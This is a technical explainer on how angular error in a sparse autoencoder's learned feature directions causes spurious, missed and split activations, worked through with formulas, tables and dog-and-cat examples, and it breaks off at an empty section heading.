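# How angular error in learned feature directions distorts the activations a sparse autoencoder reports

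## What does it mean for a learned feature direction to be off by an angle?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can name. At each layer, the larger network represents its input as vectors called activations. An activation x has n coordinates, where n is typically in the hundreds or thousands. A single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look at directions instead. For example, x may extend along one direction when the text is in French and along another when it mentions a dog. An SAE learns a large set of candidate directions and describes each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers read the weights as a record of what the larger network has represented.

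How accurately a sparse autoencoder reports activations depends on its learned feature directions. A learned direction can be close to the true one but not match it exactly, and the angle between them is the angular error.

### Features as directions

The standard model behind SAEs is linear. It treats an activation as

x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m,

where each d_j is a vector of length one, the direction of feature j, and z_j is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the model this way, with strengths that are never negative and mostly zero. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "written in French". The number of features active at once is the sparsity level, k.

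There is some direct evidence that activations add up like this. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture containing both. The sum of the first two activations was close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat, but not for the raw pixels.

The number of features m can exceed the number of dimensions n. Some feature directions must then overlap, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. This arrangement is called superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add a second condition to the definition: some procedure must still be able to read each feature back to a stated accuracy. In one of their examples, three features lie in a plane, 120° apart. If one feature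 is active at a time, a simple rule recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no procedure can tell that input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore depends on k, the number of features active at once, being small.

The overlap between two features is the cosine between their directions, ρ = d_i · d_j. The largest absolute cosine between any pair in the dictionary (the full set of directions) is the mutual coherence, μ. For m directions in n dimensions, μ is at least √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))), which is called the Welch bound. In *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial test bed (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), 16,384 features share 768 dimensions and about 34 are active at a time. The Welch bound there is 0.035, but a feature's cosine with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, so μ is at least that.

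### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes activations a_i by multiplying the input x by a matrix, adding a bias, and applying a simple nonlinear function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder reconstructs x as the sum of a_i w_i (plus a constant offset, which can be left out here), where each w_i is a learned direction of length one. Each a_i and its w_i belong to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. A latent fires when its a_i is above zero, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input.

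Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, under some rule that keeps L0 low. Three rules are common:

- **L1 penalty.** The training loss includes an extra term, λ times the sum of the activations. Smaller activations lower this term even when the same latents fire, so the rule also biases activations downward.
- **TopK.** The encoder keeps a fixed number of its largest outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero.
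- **JumpReLU.** Each latent has its own learned threshold. Below it the activation is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged.

None of these rules guarantees that L0 equals k, which in a real model nobody knows.

### Direction and activation come apart

A latent's learned direction and its activation are different things, though they are easy to conflate. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define a latent as a pair, an activation function and a decoder direction, and prove that similarity in one does not constrain similarity in the other. Even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and fire in exact proportion.

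*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a practical case of this. An SAE can learn a correct decoder direction while TopK almost never selects the matching latent, because another latent usually scores higher. The latent's activation is then useless even though its direction is correct. So a small θ does not by itself guarantee good activations, and the effect of a large θ depends on how the activations are computed from x.

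Standard SAEs use a one-pass encoder, a trained map that produces all the activations in a single step. The alternative is per-sample inference, which takes the dictionary as fixed and solves a fresh optimisation problem for every x. The usual problem is the lasso: find the activations a that minimise

½ ‖x − Σ a_i w_i‖² + λ Σ |a_i|.

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the activations times λ, which controls how strongly activations are penalized. Common algorithms start with every a_i at zero, then alternate between a small step that reduces the error and a thresholding step that sets small values back to zero, until the activations stop changing.

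A one-pass encoder is faster but loses some of this precision, as *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the loss disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse answer for each activation. A standard SAE's encoder is usually too restricted to do this.

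Wrong activations can therefore come from two problems, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates as finding the activations when the dictionary is known and finding the dictionary itself. Per-sample inference addresses the first problem. If the learned directions are tilted, the lasso still returns activations that are optimal for those tilted directions.

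The lasso is inexact even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose one feature is active with strength z, and the dictionary contains only its true direction. The objective reduces to ½(z − a)² + λa. Its minimum is at a = z − λ, so the reported activation is too small by λ. If z is below λ, the minimum is at zero and the feature is missed. Some of the error that seems to come from a wrong direction is therefore due to the sparsity penalty λa.

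### From cosine to angle

For a latent i matched to feature i, the angular error θ satisfies cos θ = w_i · d_i. Any such learned direction splits into two perpendicular parts:

w_i = cos θ · d_i + sin θ · u,

where u is a unit vector at right angles to d_i. The cosine measures how much of the true direction remains in w_i. The sine measures how much of w_i points somewhere else.

Papers nearly always give the cosine, which makes small angular errors look smaller than they are. For small angles, the cosine falls below 1 by an amount roughly proportional to θ², while the sine grows roughly in proportion to θ.

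| Cosine | Angle θ | sin θ | Share of squared length off the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.60 | 36% |

A learned direction with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the true direction is 26° off, though many would call the feature recovered. Its component perpendicular to the true direction is nearly half as long as its component along it.

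Older work on dictionary learning, the field SAEs come from, used stricter cutoffs. *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data* (2017) counts a direction as recovered only at 0.99 and uses 0.90 to mark directions that more data or training might still recover. *Dictionary learning* (2018) also uses 0.99 and equates it to an error of about 0.14, which agrees with the table. Among SAE papers, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.95 and also reports counts at 0.90. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses 0.90, and Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8.

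A cosine of 0.8, one of the looser cutoffs, is overwhelming evidence that a latent is related to a feature, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.04. But it is poor evidence that the latent measures the feature accurately. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives an example with three true features, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where the activation for a cat is the sum of the "pet" and "cat" directions. An SAE with a single latent learns a blend of two parts "pet", one part "cat" and one part "dog". If the three directions are perpendicular, the blend has a cosine of 0.82 with "pet" and passes the 0.8 cutoff. But the latent's activation on a cat is 1.22, while the true strength of "pet" is 1, and the excess comes from "cat".

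### Which latent goes with which feature

Latents are unordered and unlabeled after training, so θ is undefined until we pair latents with features. There are two main ways to do this. Nearest-cosine matching pairs each true feature with the latent that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so two features can share a latent. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the pairing with the highest total similarity that uses each latent at most once.

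Nearest-cosine matching and one-to-one matching can give very different scores. Suppose two features are 40° apart and a single latent lies halfway between them, with no other latent nearby. The latent is 20° from each feature, a cosine of 0.94. Under nearest-cosine matching, both features score 0.94 and count as recovered at a 0.90 cutoff. One-to-one matching assigns the latent to one feature and pairs the other with an unrelated latent at a cosine near zero, so the average drops to about 0.47. Nearest-cosine matching is the more optimistic method because the angle it gives for a feature can never be larger than the one-to-one angle.

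Duplicate latents raise a similar problem. The recovery rate in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) counts a feature as found if at least one latent aligns with it, so five latents crowded around one feature do not lower the rate. Dictionary size also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features. A one-to-one pairing then covers at most a quarter of the features, and they average cosine only over the matched pairs, so the unmatched features do not lower the average. To judge whether latents fire correctly, they instead pair each latent with its nearest feature.

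In practice, the choice between Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching sometimes hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared latents across two trained SAEs and found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. Their dictionaries were the same size, though, which makes the two methods more likely to agree.

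### What goes wrong with the activations

Once θ is large enough to matter, the errors take a few recognisable forms.

A spurious activation occurs when a latent fires even though its matched feature is absent. For example, a "dog" latent whose direction is tilted toward "cat" can fire on a photograph of a cat with no dog in it.

The opposite error is missing a weak feature. A small dog in the corner of a busy street scene adds little to x, and the "dog" latent stays at zero. Tilt is one of several possible causes. The sparsity rule alone can cause this error, as the lasso calculation showed. Paulo and Belrose mention another cause, where a general latent for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because a more specific "lion" latent fires instead.

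Split attribution occurs when two or more latents share the strength of one feature. For example, a photograph of a single dog moderately activates both a latent near "dog" and another near "puppy", and neither activation matches the feature's strength.

### Whether there is a true direction to miss

All of this assumes that d_i exists. Researchers build it into artificial data, but in a trained network its existence is a hypothesis that not everyone accepts. Klindt and colleagues, who base their theory on underlying variables of this kind, concede that the assumption is "somewhat controversial" and compare it to positing a Platonic reality. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different sets of latents. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space rather than a list of the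 features "truly used" by the model. But they also trace the disagreement between runs to a training problem with many local optima, so true directions could exist even if individual runs miss them.

Another doubt is whether every feature is a single direction. Shi and colleagues review work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, each in a two-dimensional plane of the activation space, and in which editing those planes changes the network's answers. The circles may not be features themselves, because correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer can also form a circle. If the circle is the real feature, no single w_i could be correct for it, and θ is undefined.

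## What happens when a tilted latent is read on its own?

Suppose that true directions do exist, and that one learned direction, w_i, sits at an angle θ from its feature's direction d_i. The simplest way to read the latent ignores all the others. Take the inner product of w_i with the activation x, and compare the result with a threshold τ:

r_i = w_i · x

a_i = r_i if r_i is above τ, and a_i = 0 otherwise.

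A JumpReLU autoencoder computes exactly this if its encoder weights equal its decoder directions and it has no bias. Most encoders have separate weights, which can make the errors smaller or larger.

Multiplying and thresholding also appears in the theory of dictionary learning. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) use it in an algorithm that improves a rough dictionary step by step. They preferred it to solving a problem with an L1 penalty because that solution has no explicit formula in terms of the dictionary, which makes it hard to analyse when the dictionary contains errors.

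### Signal and crosstalk

Now substitute x = Σ z_j d_j and w_i = cos θ · d_i + sin θ · u, where u is the unit vector at right angles to d_i toward which w_i leans. The reading becomes

r_i = cos θ · z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (cos θ · (d_i · d_j) + sin θ · (u · d_j)).

The first term is the latent's own signal. The sum is crosstalk, the part of the reading that comes from other features. The piece with d_i · d_j comes from overlap between the true directions, so a latent with no tilt would have it too. The piece with u · d_j exists only because of the tilt.

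Real activations also contain noise and structure that the linear model leaves out, which Shi and colleagues represent with a separate term in their general formula for linear readouts. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, tilting the latent does not change the typical size of the noise it picks up, because w_i has length one at any angle.

A tilt of θ multiplies the signal by cos θ and adds leakage proportional to sin θ. When θ is small, the fraction of signal lost is therefore roughly proportional to θ², while the leakage is roughly proportional to θ. At 10°, the signal loses 1.5%, and a feature lying along the tilt direction u leaks in at 17% of its strength. At 5°, the loss is 0.4% and the leak is 9%.

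Nguyen, Soni and Hegde (2018) give a proof with the same asymmetry in *On Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries from Incomplete Samples*. They measure error by the distance δ between the learned and true unit vectors, which is about θ when θ is small. The latent's own signal is multiplied by at least 1 − δ²/2, while their bound on the typical size of the crosstalk has a term proportional to δ.

Losing 1.5% of the signal hardly matters, and anyone who knew the angle could correct for it. But the leakage from other features depends on which of them are active, so no fixed correction removes it.

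A leak at 17% strength is also easy to overlook, because it usually produces a weak activation and people tend to look at strong ones. For example, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a language model name each latent from the five texts that activated it most and some texts that did not activate it at all. Neither group contains weak spurious activations. Their follow-up test sampled from all the activating texts, so it could catch some of these activations, but it used only three activating texts per latent.

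The two sources of crosstalk can add up or cancel. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.15, the average for closest neighbours in SynthSAEBench. With no tilt, the neighbour leaks in at 15% of its strength. Tilting the latent 10° directly toward the neighbour raises this to 32%. Tilting it 10° directly away lowers it to −2%, so the tilted latent picks up less of this neighbour than a perfectly aligned one would. A tilt in a random direction would change the leak much less.

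### What a threshold costs

A threshold can remove leakage, but it also removes weak true activations. To see how many, let all the true directions be perpendicular, so that crosstalk comes only from the tilt. Let u point along the direction of one other feature j, whose strength never exceeds Z.

When feature j is active alone at full strength, the reading is Z sin θ. The latent stays silent only if τ is at least that high. When feature i is active alone with strength z, the reading is z cos θ, and the latent fires only if this exceeds τ. A latent that never fires on feature j alone therefore detects feature i alone only if

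z > Z sin θ / cos θ = Z tan θ.

When feature i is active alone, any activation at or below Z tan θ is lost. The last column of the table covers the case where feature j's maximum strength is twice feature i's.

| Cosine of w_i with d_i | Detection floor, Z tan θ | Floor as a share of feature i's maximum, if Z is twice that maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 Z | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 Z | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.48 Z | 0.97 |
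| 0.80 | 0.75 Z | 1.50 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, the strict cutoff from dictionary learning, the latent misses activations of feature i weaker than about a seventh of Z. At 0.80, if feature j is twice as strong as feature i, the latent never fires on feature i alone.

This floor assumes that the tilt points entirely at one feature and that the threshold must reject every leak from it. If u points only partly at feature j, the floor shrinks by the factor u · d_j. If feature j rarely reaches full strength, a lower threshold detects more true activations but occasionally lets through a spurious one. The floor also applies only when feature j is absent, because when both features are active, the leak adds to the signal and can push a very weak activation of feature i over the threshold.

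Rescaling the latent does not help, because it multiplies signal and leakage by the same number. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, illustrate this with three directions in a plane, 120° apart. They shrink the readouts until no crosstalk term is larger than 0.05, but this also reduces the reading of each feature to a tenth or a twentieth of its strength. When they scale each readout so that its own feature reads correctly, the crosstalk is 0.5.

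Other sparsity rules have the same trade-off in different forms. Some encoders use a negative bias instead of a threshold. The bias removes small crosstalk but also shrinks the true signals, as Shi and colleagues point out. At a cosine of 0.90, rejecting leakage from a feature of strength 1 takes a bias of about −0.44, and a true strength of 1 then reads as 0.46. Under TopK, the cutoff changes with each input because it depends on the other latents' scores.

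Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an active feature always has a strength of at least some constant C, which rules out weak activations. They also assume that every learned direction is within a distance of order 1/log n of the true one. Thresholding at C/2 then finds exactly the right set of active features with very high probability.

The proof also assumes that feature strengths can be positive or negative and average to zero, so leaks from different features partly cancel. The usual model behind SAEs has no negative strengths, which removes this source of cancellation. The proof is therefore only weak reassurance about an SAE latent whose cosine with its feature is 0.90 when that feature is often faint.

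### An example with dogs and cats

Suppose "dog" and "cat" have perpendicular directions, and the "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.90 with "dog" and is tilted directly toward "cat". Its reading is then 0.90 times the dog strength plus 0.44 times the cat strength. The table shows how the latent responds to six photographs as the threshold rises.

| Photograph | Dog strength | Cat strength | Reading | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 |
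|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | fires | fires | fires |
| Small dog | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | fires | fires | missed |
| Distant dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | fires | missed | missed |
| Large cat | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | spurious | spurious | silent |
| Small cat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.22 | spurious | silent | silent |
| Small dog with large cat | 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | fires | fires | fires |

At τ = 0.1 the latent fires on all four dogs but also on both cats. At τ = 0.3 it misses one dog and fires on one cat. At τ = 0.5 it fires on neither cat but misses two dogs, both of which lie below the floor of 0.48. No threshold classifies all six photographs correctly, because the large cat has a higher reading than the small dog. With a perfectly aligned latent, any positive threshold below 0.2 would work.

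In the last photograph, the latent correctly fires at all three thresholds, since there is a dog. But its activation is 0.80, twice the true strength, and more than half of that comes from the cat. A score based only on whether latents fire would miss this error. A researcher comparing activations would conclude that the small dog was almost as prominent as the large dog in the first photograph, where the activation is 0.90.

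### When the encoder has its own weights

In all these calculations, the decoder direction w_i does two jobs: it detects the feature and it rebuilds x. Most SAEs split the jobs. Each latent has a second vector, its encoder weights e_i, which training adjusts separately. With a bias b_i, the reading becomes

r_i = (e_i · d_i) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (e_i · d_j) z_j + b_i.

Detection depends on how e_i lines up with the true directions, not on the decoder's angle θ, so the floor changes from Z tan θ to Z (e_i · d_j) / (e_i · d_i). If the "dog" latent's encoder weights pointed exactly along "dog", the latent would never fire on a cat, however badly its decoder was tilted. An encoder tilted 26° toward "cat" would bring back all the errors in the table, even with a perfect decoder.

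Detecting with one set of vectors and rebuilding with another is older than SAEs. Signal processing researchers call the detecting set a sensing dictionary. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) builds one from knowledge of which features tend to be active, and reports that it makes simple thresholding more accurate.

Training pushes an SAE's encoder to cancel some leakage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) derives the ideal encoder for a fixed set of active latents. Each latent's encoder direction e_i should satisfy e_i · w_i = 1 for its own decoder direction w_i, and e_i · w_j = 0 for the decoder direction w_j of every other active latent. Different inputs activate different sets, so a single encoder can only approximate this.

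They then trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the encoder had separate weights, latents that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but the products e_i · w_j for these pairs stayed close to zero. The encoder was therefore suppressing most of the crosstalk between them.

They also tested SAEs in which the encoder had to use the decoder directions and could only add a bias. The learned biases came close to the values that would cancel the average crosstalk a latent receives when it fires. A bias is the same on every input, so it can cancel only the average. When the encoder had no bias either, training instead pushed the decoder directions of latents that fire together toward right angles. If the true directions of those features overlap, this push would create angular error.

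Costa and Tolooshams measure crosstalk between learned directions, however, and the errors in a latent's activation come from the true ones. An encoder can cancel the first kind completely and still give wrong activations. Suppose two perpendicular features are both active, latent 1 leans toward feature 2 by an angle θ, and latent 2 is exactly right. The encoder that meets their target gives

a_1 = z_1 / cos θ

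a_2 = z_2 − z_1 tan θ.

The reconstruction is perfect as long as both activations are positive, and latent 1 no longer picks up feature 2. But latent 2, whose direction is correct, now reads too low by z_1 tan θ. At a cosine of 0.90, a dog of strength 1 hides any cat weaker than 0.48.

Linear encoders can also cancel only a limited amount of crosstalk when features outnumber dimensions. Borobia and colleagues prove that if the encoder reads every feature's own strength correctly, the mean squared crosstalk between pairs of features is at least the square of the Welch bound. In SynthSAEBench, the root-mean-square crosstalk is therefore at least 0.035.

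They also calculated that, with the best possible linear readout, the mean squared crosstalk on 40 released decoder matrices, 24 of them from SAEs, was between 0.6% and 20% above the limit. Random directions came within 0.05% of it. Crosstalk this small need not cause wrong firings if the true activations are strong, because a threshold can separate the two. But it can add up when many features are active at once.

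An encoder with separate weights can also lower its squared error without detecting features any better. Shi and colleagues give a case with m uncorrelated features of equal variance, whose directions are evenly spread in n dimensions. The best separate readout has m/n times less squared error than the feature directions, a factor of 21 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. But this readout is just the feature directions multiplied by n/m, so it shrinks signal and leakage equally and leaves their ratio unchanged.

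Trained encoders point well away from their decoders. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.57 between the two, an angle of about 55°. Their SAE had 9,216 latents and worked on embeddings, each a vector summarising the abstract of a machine learning paper. Latents with a close neighbour tended to have a lower encoder-decoder cosine, though the correlation was slight. The researchers attribute this to crowded latents needing an encoder that avoids their neighbours.

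The more recent *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives figures for SAEs trained on language model activations. The average is about 0.8 for Gemma-2-9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers, and values for Llama-3.1-8B are considerably lower.

A low cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder can be a good sign, because the encoder may be tilted to cancel interference from other features. Suppose the decoder direction d_i is correct and the encoder exactly cancels q other features with random directions. The encoder then loses the part of d_i that those features can reproduce, which leaves a cosine of about √(1 − q/n) in n dimensions. The embeddings had 1,536 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.57 would let the encoder cancel roughly 1,040 features. However, after rescaling to restore the signal, the noise would be 1.75 times as large as it would be for an encoder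 pointing along d_i.

But an encoder that had turned 55° toward other features would have the same cosine of 0.57, and its latent would respond strongly to those features. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know the true directions, or at least which features are present in each input.

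## How does one feature come to be split between neighbouring latents?

When a latent's direction is tilted away from its feature, the latent cannot reconstruct all of that feature, and other latents fire to make up the difference. This happens because per-sample inference fits all the activations to x together, so each activation depends on the part of x that the other latents do not reconstruct. Training pushes one-pass encoders toward the same kind of fit. If a latent is read on its own, its activation does not depend on the other latents.

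The calculations below assume that a single feature with direction d is active with strength z, that there is no noise, and that activations cannot be negative.

### What one latent leaves over

Let x = z d, and let w_1 be the latent matched to this feature, at an angle θ from d. If only w_1 may fire, the squared error ‖z d − a_1 w_1‖² is smallest at a_1 = z cos θ. The part left over, called the residual, is

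r = z d − z cos θ · w_1 = z sin θ · v,

where v is a unit vector at right angles to w_1. Changing a_1 cannot shrink the residual, because w_1 has no component along v. At 10° the residual has 17% of the feature's length, and at a cosine of 0.90 it has 44%.

Any other latent w_2 with a positive inner product v · w_2 can reduce this error. With both latents firing and ρ = w_1 · w_2, the best activations are

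a_2 = z sin θ (v · w_2) / (1 − ρ²)

a_1 = z cos θ − ρ a_2.

If the two latents overlap (ρ > 0), the second reduces the first's activation. These formulas don't depend on the direction of the second latent's own feature, so w_2 can fire because w_1 is tilted, even if w_2 is perfectly aligned with a feature that is absent from the input.

The residual points mostly away from the tilt. If w_1 tilts from d toward a direction u, then v = sin θ · d − cos θ · u, which is close to −u when θ is small. As the last section showed, a "dog" latent that tilts toward "cat" fires on cats. On a photograph of a dog, it also leaves a residual that points away from "cat". The latent that reconstructs this residual lies on the opposite side of "dog" from "cat", and might be a latent for "puppy".

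### Two latents on either side of a feature

The split is easiest to see when d lies in the same plane as w_1 and w_2 and between them. Let φ be the angle from w_1 to w_2. The part of d at right angles to w_1 has length sin θ, and only w_2 can supply it, at sin φ per unit of activation. That fixes a_2, and matching the part of d along w_1 then fixes a_1:

a_1 = z sin(φ − θ) / sin φ

a_2 = z sin θ / sin φ.

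With these activations the two latents rebuild x exactly. The table gives them for a tilt of θ = 10°.

| Angle φ between the latents | Cosine ρ | a_1 / z | a_2 / z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The angular error of w_1 is the same in every row, but the activation of w_1 falls from 0.88 to 0.51 as the neighbour gets closer. Two latents separated by a small angle point in nearly the same direction, so the second needs a large activation to supply the missing part of d.

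In the last row, d lies halfway between the latents, and each has a cosine of 0.985 with d. Both would pass a 0.95 cutoff for recovering the feature, but neither activates at much more than half the feature's strength. Reconstruction error is zero in all three rows, so it can't be used to detect the problem either.

The two activations still add up to 1.08, 1.03 and 1.02 times z in the three rows, so someone who knew which latents to add could recover z to within 8%. But a person looking at one latent at a time would see a photograph of an adult dog with a "dog" activation of 0.68 and a "puppy" activation of 0.35.

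This kind of split happens because the dictionary has no latent pointing exactly along d. Such a latent could rebuild x with an activation of z, which is lower than the total activation of either pair, so an L1 penalty does not by itself favour the split.

Things change when d lies on the far side of w_1, so that w_1 is between d and w_2. The exact solution is then

a_1 = z sin(φ + θ) / sin φ

a_2 = −z sin θ / sin φ.

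For θ = 10° and φ = 30° these are 1.29 z and −0.35 z. Activations can't be negative, so the best available choice is a_2 = 0 and a_1 = z cos θ, which is 0.98 z. The first latent is then nearly right, and a residual of 0.17 z remains unless a third latent can reduce it. When the "dog" latent tilts toward the "cat" latent, the "cat" latent is the neighbour whose activation would have to be negative. If a cat is also present, the "cat" activation can fall without becoming negative, which is how a tilted "dog" latent hid weak cats in the last section.

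### When the lasso switches on a neighbour

The two-latent formulas minimise only reconstruction error. The lasso also adds a penalty of λ per unit of activation, so a neighbour has to reduce the error by enough to offset its penalty. *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* (Duval and Peyré, 2015) gives the standard conditions for a lasso solution. When activations are non-negative, the residual's inner product must be exactly λ with every firing latent and at most λ with every silent one.

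Suppose that only w_1 fires. Its activation is z cos θ − λ, and the residual is z sin θ · v + λ w_1. The inner product of w_2 with this residual is z sin θ (v · w_2) + λρ. The neighbour therefore switches on when

z sin θ (v · w_2) > λ(1 − ρ).

Overlap between the latents lowers the threshold on the right-hand side. The penalty shrinks a_1 by λ, and a neighbour that overlaps w_1 can make up for some of that lost activation as well as reconstruct the part of the feature that w_1 misses because of its tilt.

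For a given ρ, the worst case has w_2 in the plane of w_1 and v, where v · w_2 = √(1 − ρ²). The neighbour then stays silent only if

sin θ ≤ (λ/z) √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

The square root equals tan(φ/2). With λ/z = 0.1, the largest tolerated angles are 5.7° at ρ = 0, 3.3° at ρ = 0.5 and 1.3° at ρ = 0.9. A cosine of 0.99, the strictest cutoff in common use, corresponds to 8.1°, which exceeds all three limits. Most neighbours will not lie exactly in this plane, and the lasso tolerates larger angles for those.

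When both latents fire, each activation equals its exact value minus λ/(1 + ρ). At θ = 10°, φ = 30° and λ = 0.1 z, the activations are 0.63 z and 0.29 z instead of 0.68 z and 0.35 z.

The condition depends on z, so the same pair of latents can split strong activations of a feature but not weak ones. With θ = 10° and φ = 60°, the first latent starts to fire at about z = 1.02 λ and the neighbour at z = 3.3 λ. As z grows much larger, the ratio of their activations approaches a constant, which can help identify this kind of split in a real model.

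A larger λ would keep the neighbour inactive. At ρ = 0.5 and a 10° tilt, this requires a λ of about 0.30 z, but the first latent's activation is then only 0.68 z, and the lasso misses any feature weaker than about 0.3 z.

Signal processing researchers faced a similar problem long before SAEs. To locate a few sharp spikes in a blurred signal, they usually lay a grid over the possible positions and give each grid point its own dictionary direction. Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing*, pointed out that no physical signal is truly sparse in a dictionary fixed in advance, such as a grid of frequencies. Duval and Peyré found that the lasso on a fine grid can return up to twice as many spikes as there are, because it replaces a spike with the two nearest grid points.

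Their 2015 paper proves that even when every true position is on the grid, the lasso can return each spike as a pair, with one spike at the correct grid point and one at a point next to it. This happens on sufficiently fine grids under arbitrarily small noise, given a suitably small λ and some technical conditions. Both spikes in a pair have the correct sign, and the side on which the extra one appears depends on the whole set of spikes. An L1 penalty can therefore split a feature even when one latent has the correct direction, if that latent has very close neighbours, so a split doesn't prove that a latent is tilted.

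When several features are active, the penalty can leave a correct latent at zero. Suppose x is the sum of two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and the dictionary has an exact latent for each, plus a third latent tilted 10° from the first feature toward the second. The two exact latents reconstruct x with a total activation of 2. The tilted latent and the second exact latent also reconstruct it, with activations of 1.02 and 0.82, which total 1.84. When λ is small, the lasso solution uses the pair with the smaller total, so the first exact latent stays at zero although its feature is present and its direction is exactly right.

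### A fixed number of slots

TopK limits the number of active latents to K (distinct from the sparsity level k) but does not penalize the size of their activations. An ideal version would try every set of K latents and keep the one with the smallest reconstruction error.

If K is larger than k, TopK fills the spare slots with whichever latents reduce the residual. It does this for any reduction, however small, so it has no tolerated angle as the lasso does. A close neighbour on the right side of d takes the shares in the table above. If there is no such neighbour, TopK uses an unrelated latent. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to v typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with it. At θ = 10°, the ideal TopK would fire this latent at about 2% of z. The lasso with λ/z = 0.1 would leave it silent until θ reached about 50°.

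When only a few latents can fire at once, a spurious latent can displace a real one. Suppose a dog of strength z and a faint cat of strength s are both present, only K = 2 latents can fire, and the "cat" latent is exact and perpendicular to both "dog" and "puppy". Firing "dog" and "puppy" reconstructs the dog perfectly and leaves a squared error of s², while firing "dog" and "cat" leaves z² sin² θ. The best choice therefore drops the cat whenever s < z sin θ. This means dropping any cat weaker than 0.17 z at a tilt of θ = 10°, and any cat weaker than 0.44 z at a cosine of 0.90.

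A one-pass TopK encoder cannot compare different sets of latents. If its weights equal the decoder directions and the "dog" and "puppy" latents are 30° apart, their scores are 0.98 z and 0.94 z, so the cat feature needs a strength above 0.94 z to be selected. The reconstruction is also 1.86 times as long as x, because each of the two latents has an activation close to the dog feature's full strength.

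Separate encoder weights can fix the double counting. Costa and Tolooshams derived a condition for the ideal encoder under which each latent does not respond to the decoder directions of the others that fire with it. On this input, such an encoder gives exactly 0.68 z and 0.35 z. The split therefore remains even when the encoder cancels all crosstalk between the learned directions, and the cat must still have a strength above 0.35 z to be selected.

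The number of slots also affects the directions an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input, where one feature tended to appear with each of the other four. They trained SAEs with BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of firing latents over a batch of inputs. With that average set to 2, the SAE learned the true directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8. The latents for the other four features tilted toward the shared feature. When the shared feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents tilted away from it.

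This tilt lowers reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features and an average of 11 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only 5 latents to fire. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit. This limit was too low, and it affected every latent. With a limit of 18, training also produced mixed directions, but many latents remained correct. An SAE whose limit started too high and fell to 11 during training still learned the true features, while one whose limit rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong directions.

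A measure based on overlap between decoder directions suggests that most SAEs in common use allow too few latents to fire. If so, this shortage probably often causes tilt in practice. Allowing more latents to fire afterwards does not help much, because the tilted latents leave residuals that their neighbours can fill.

### One latent at a time

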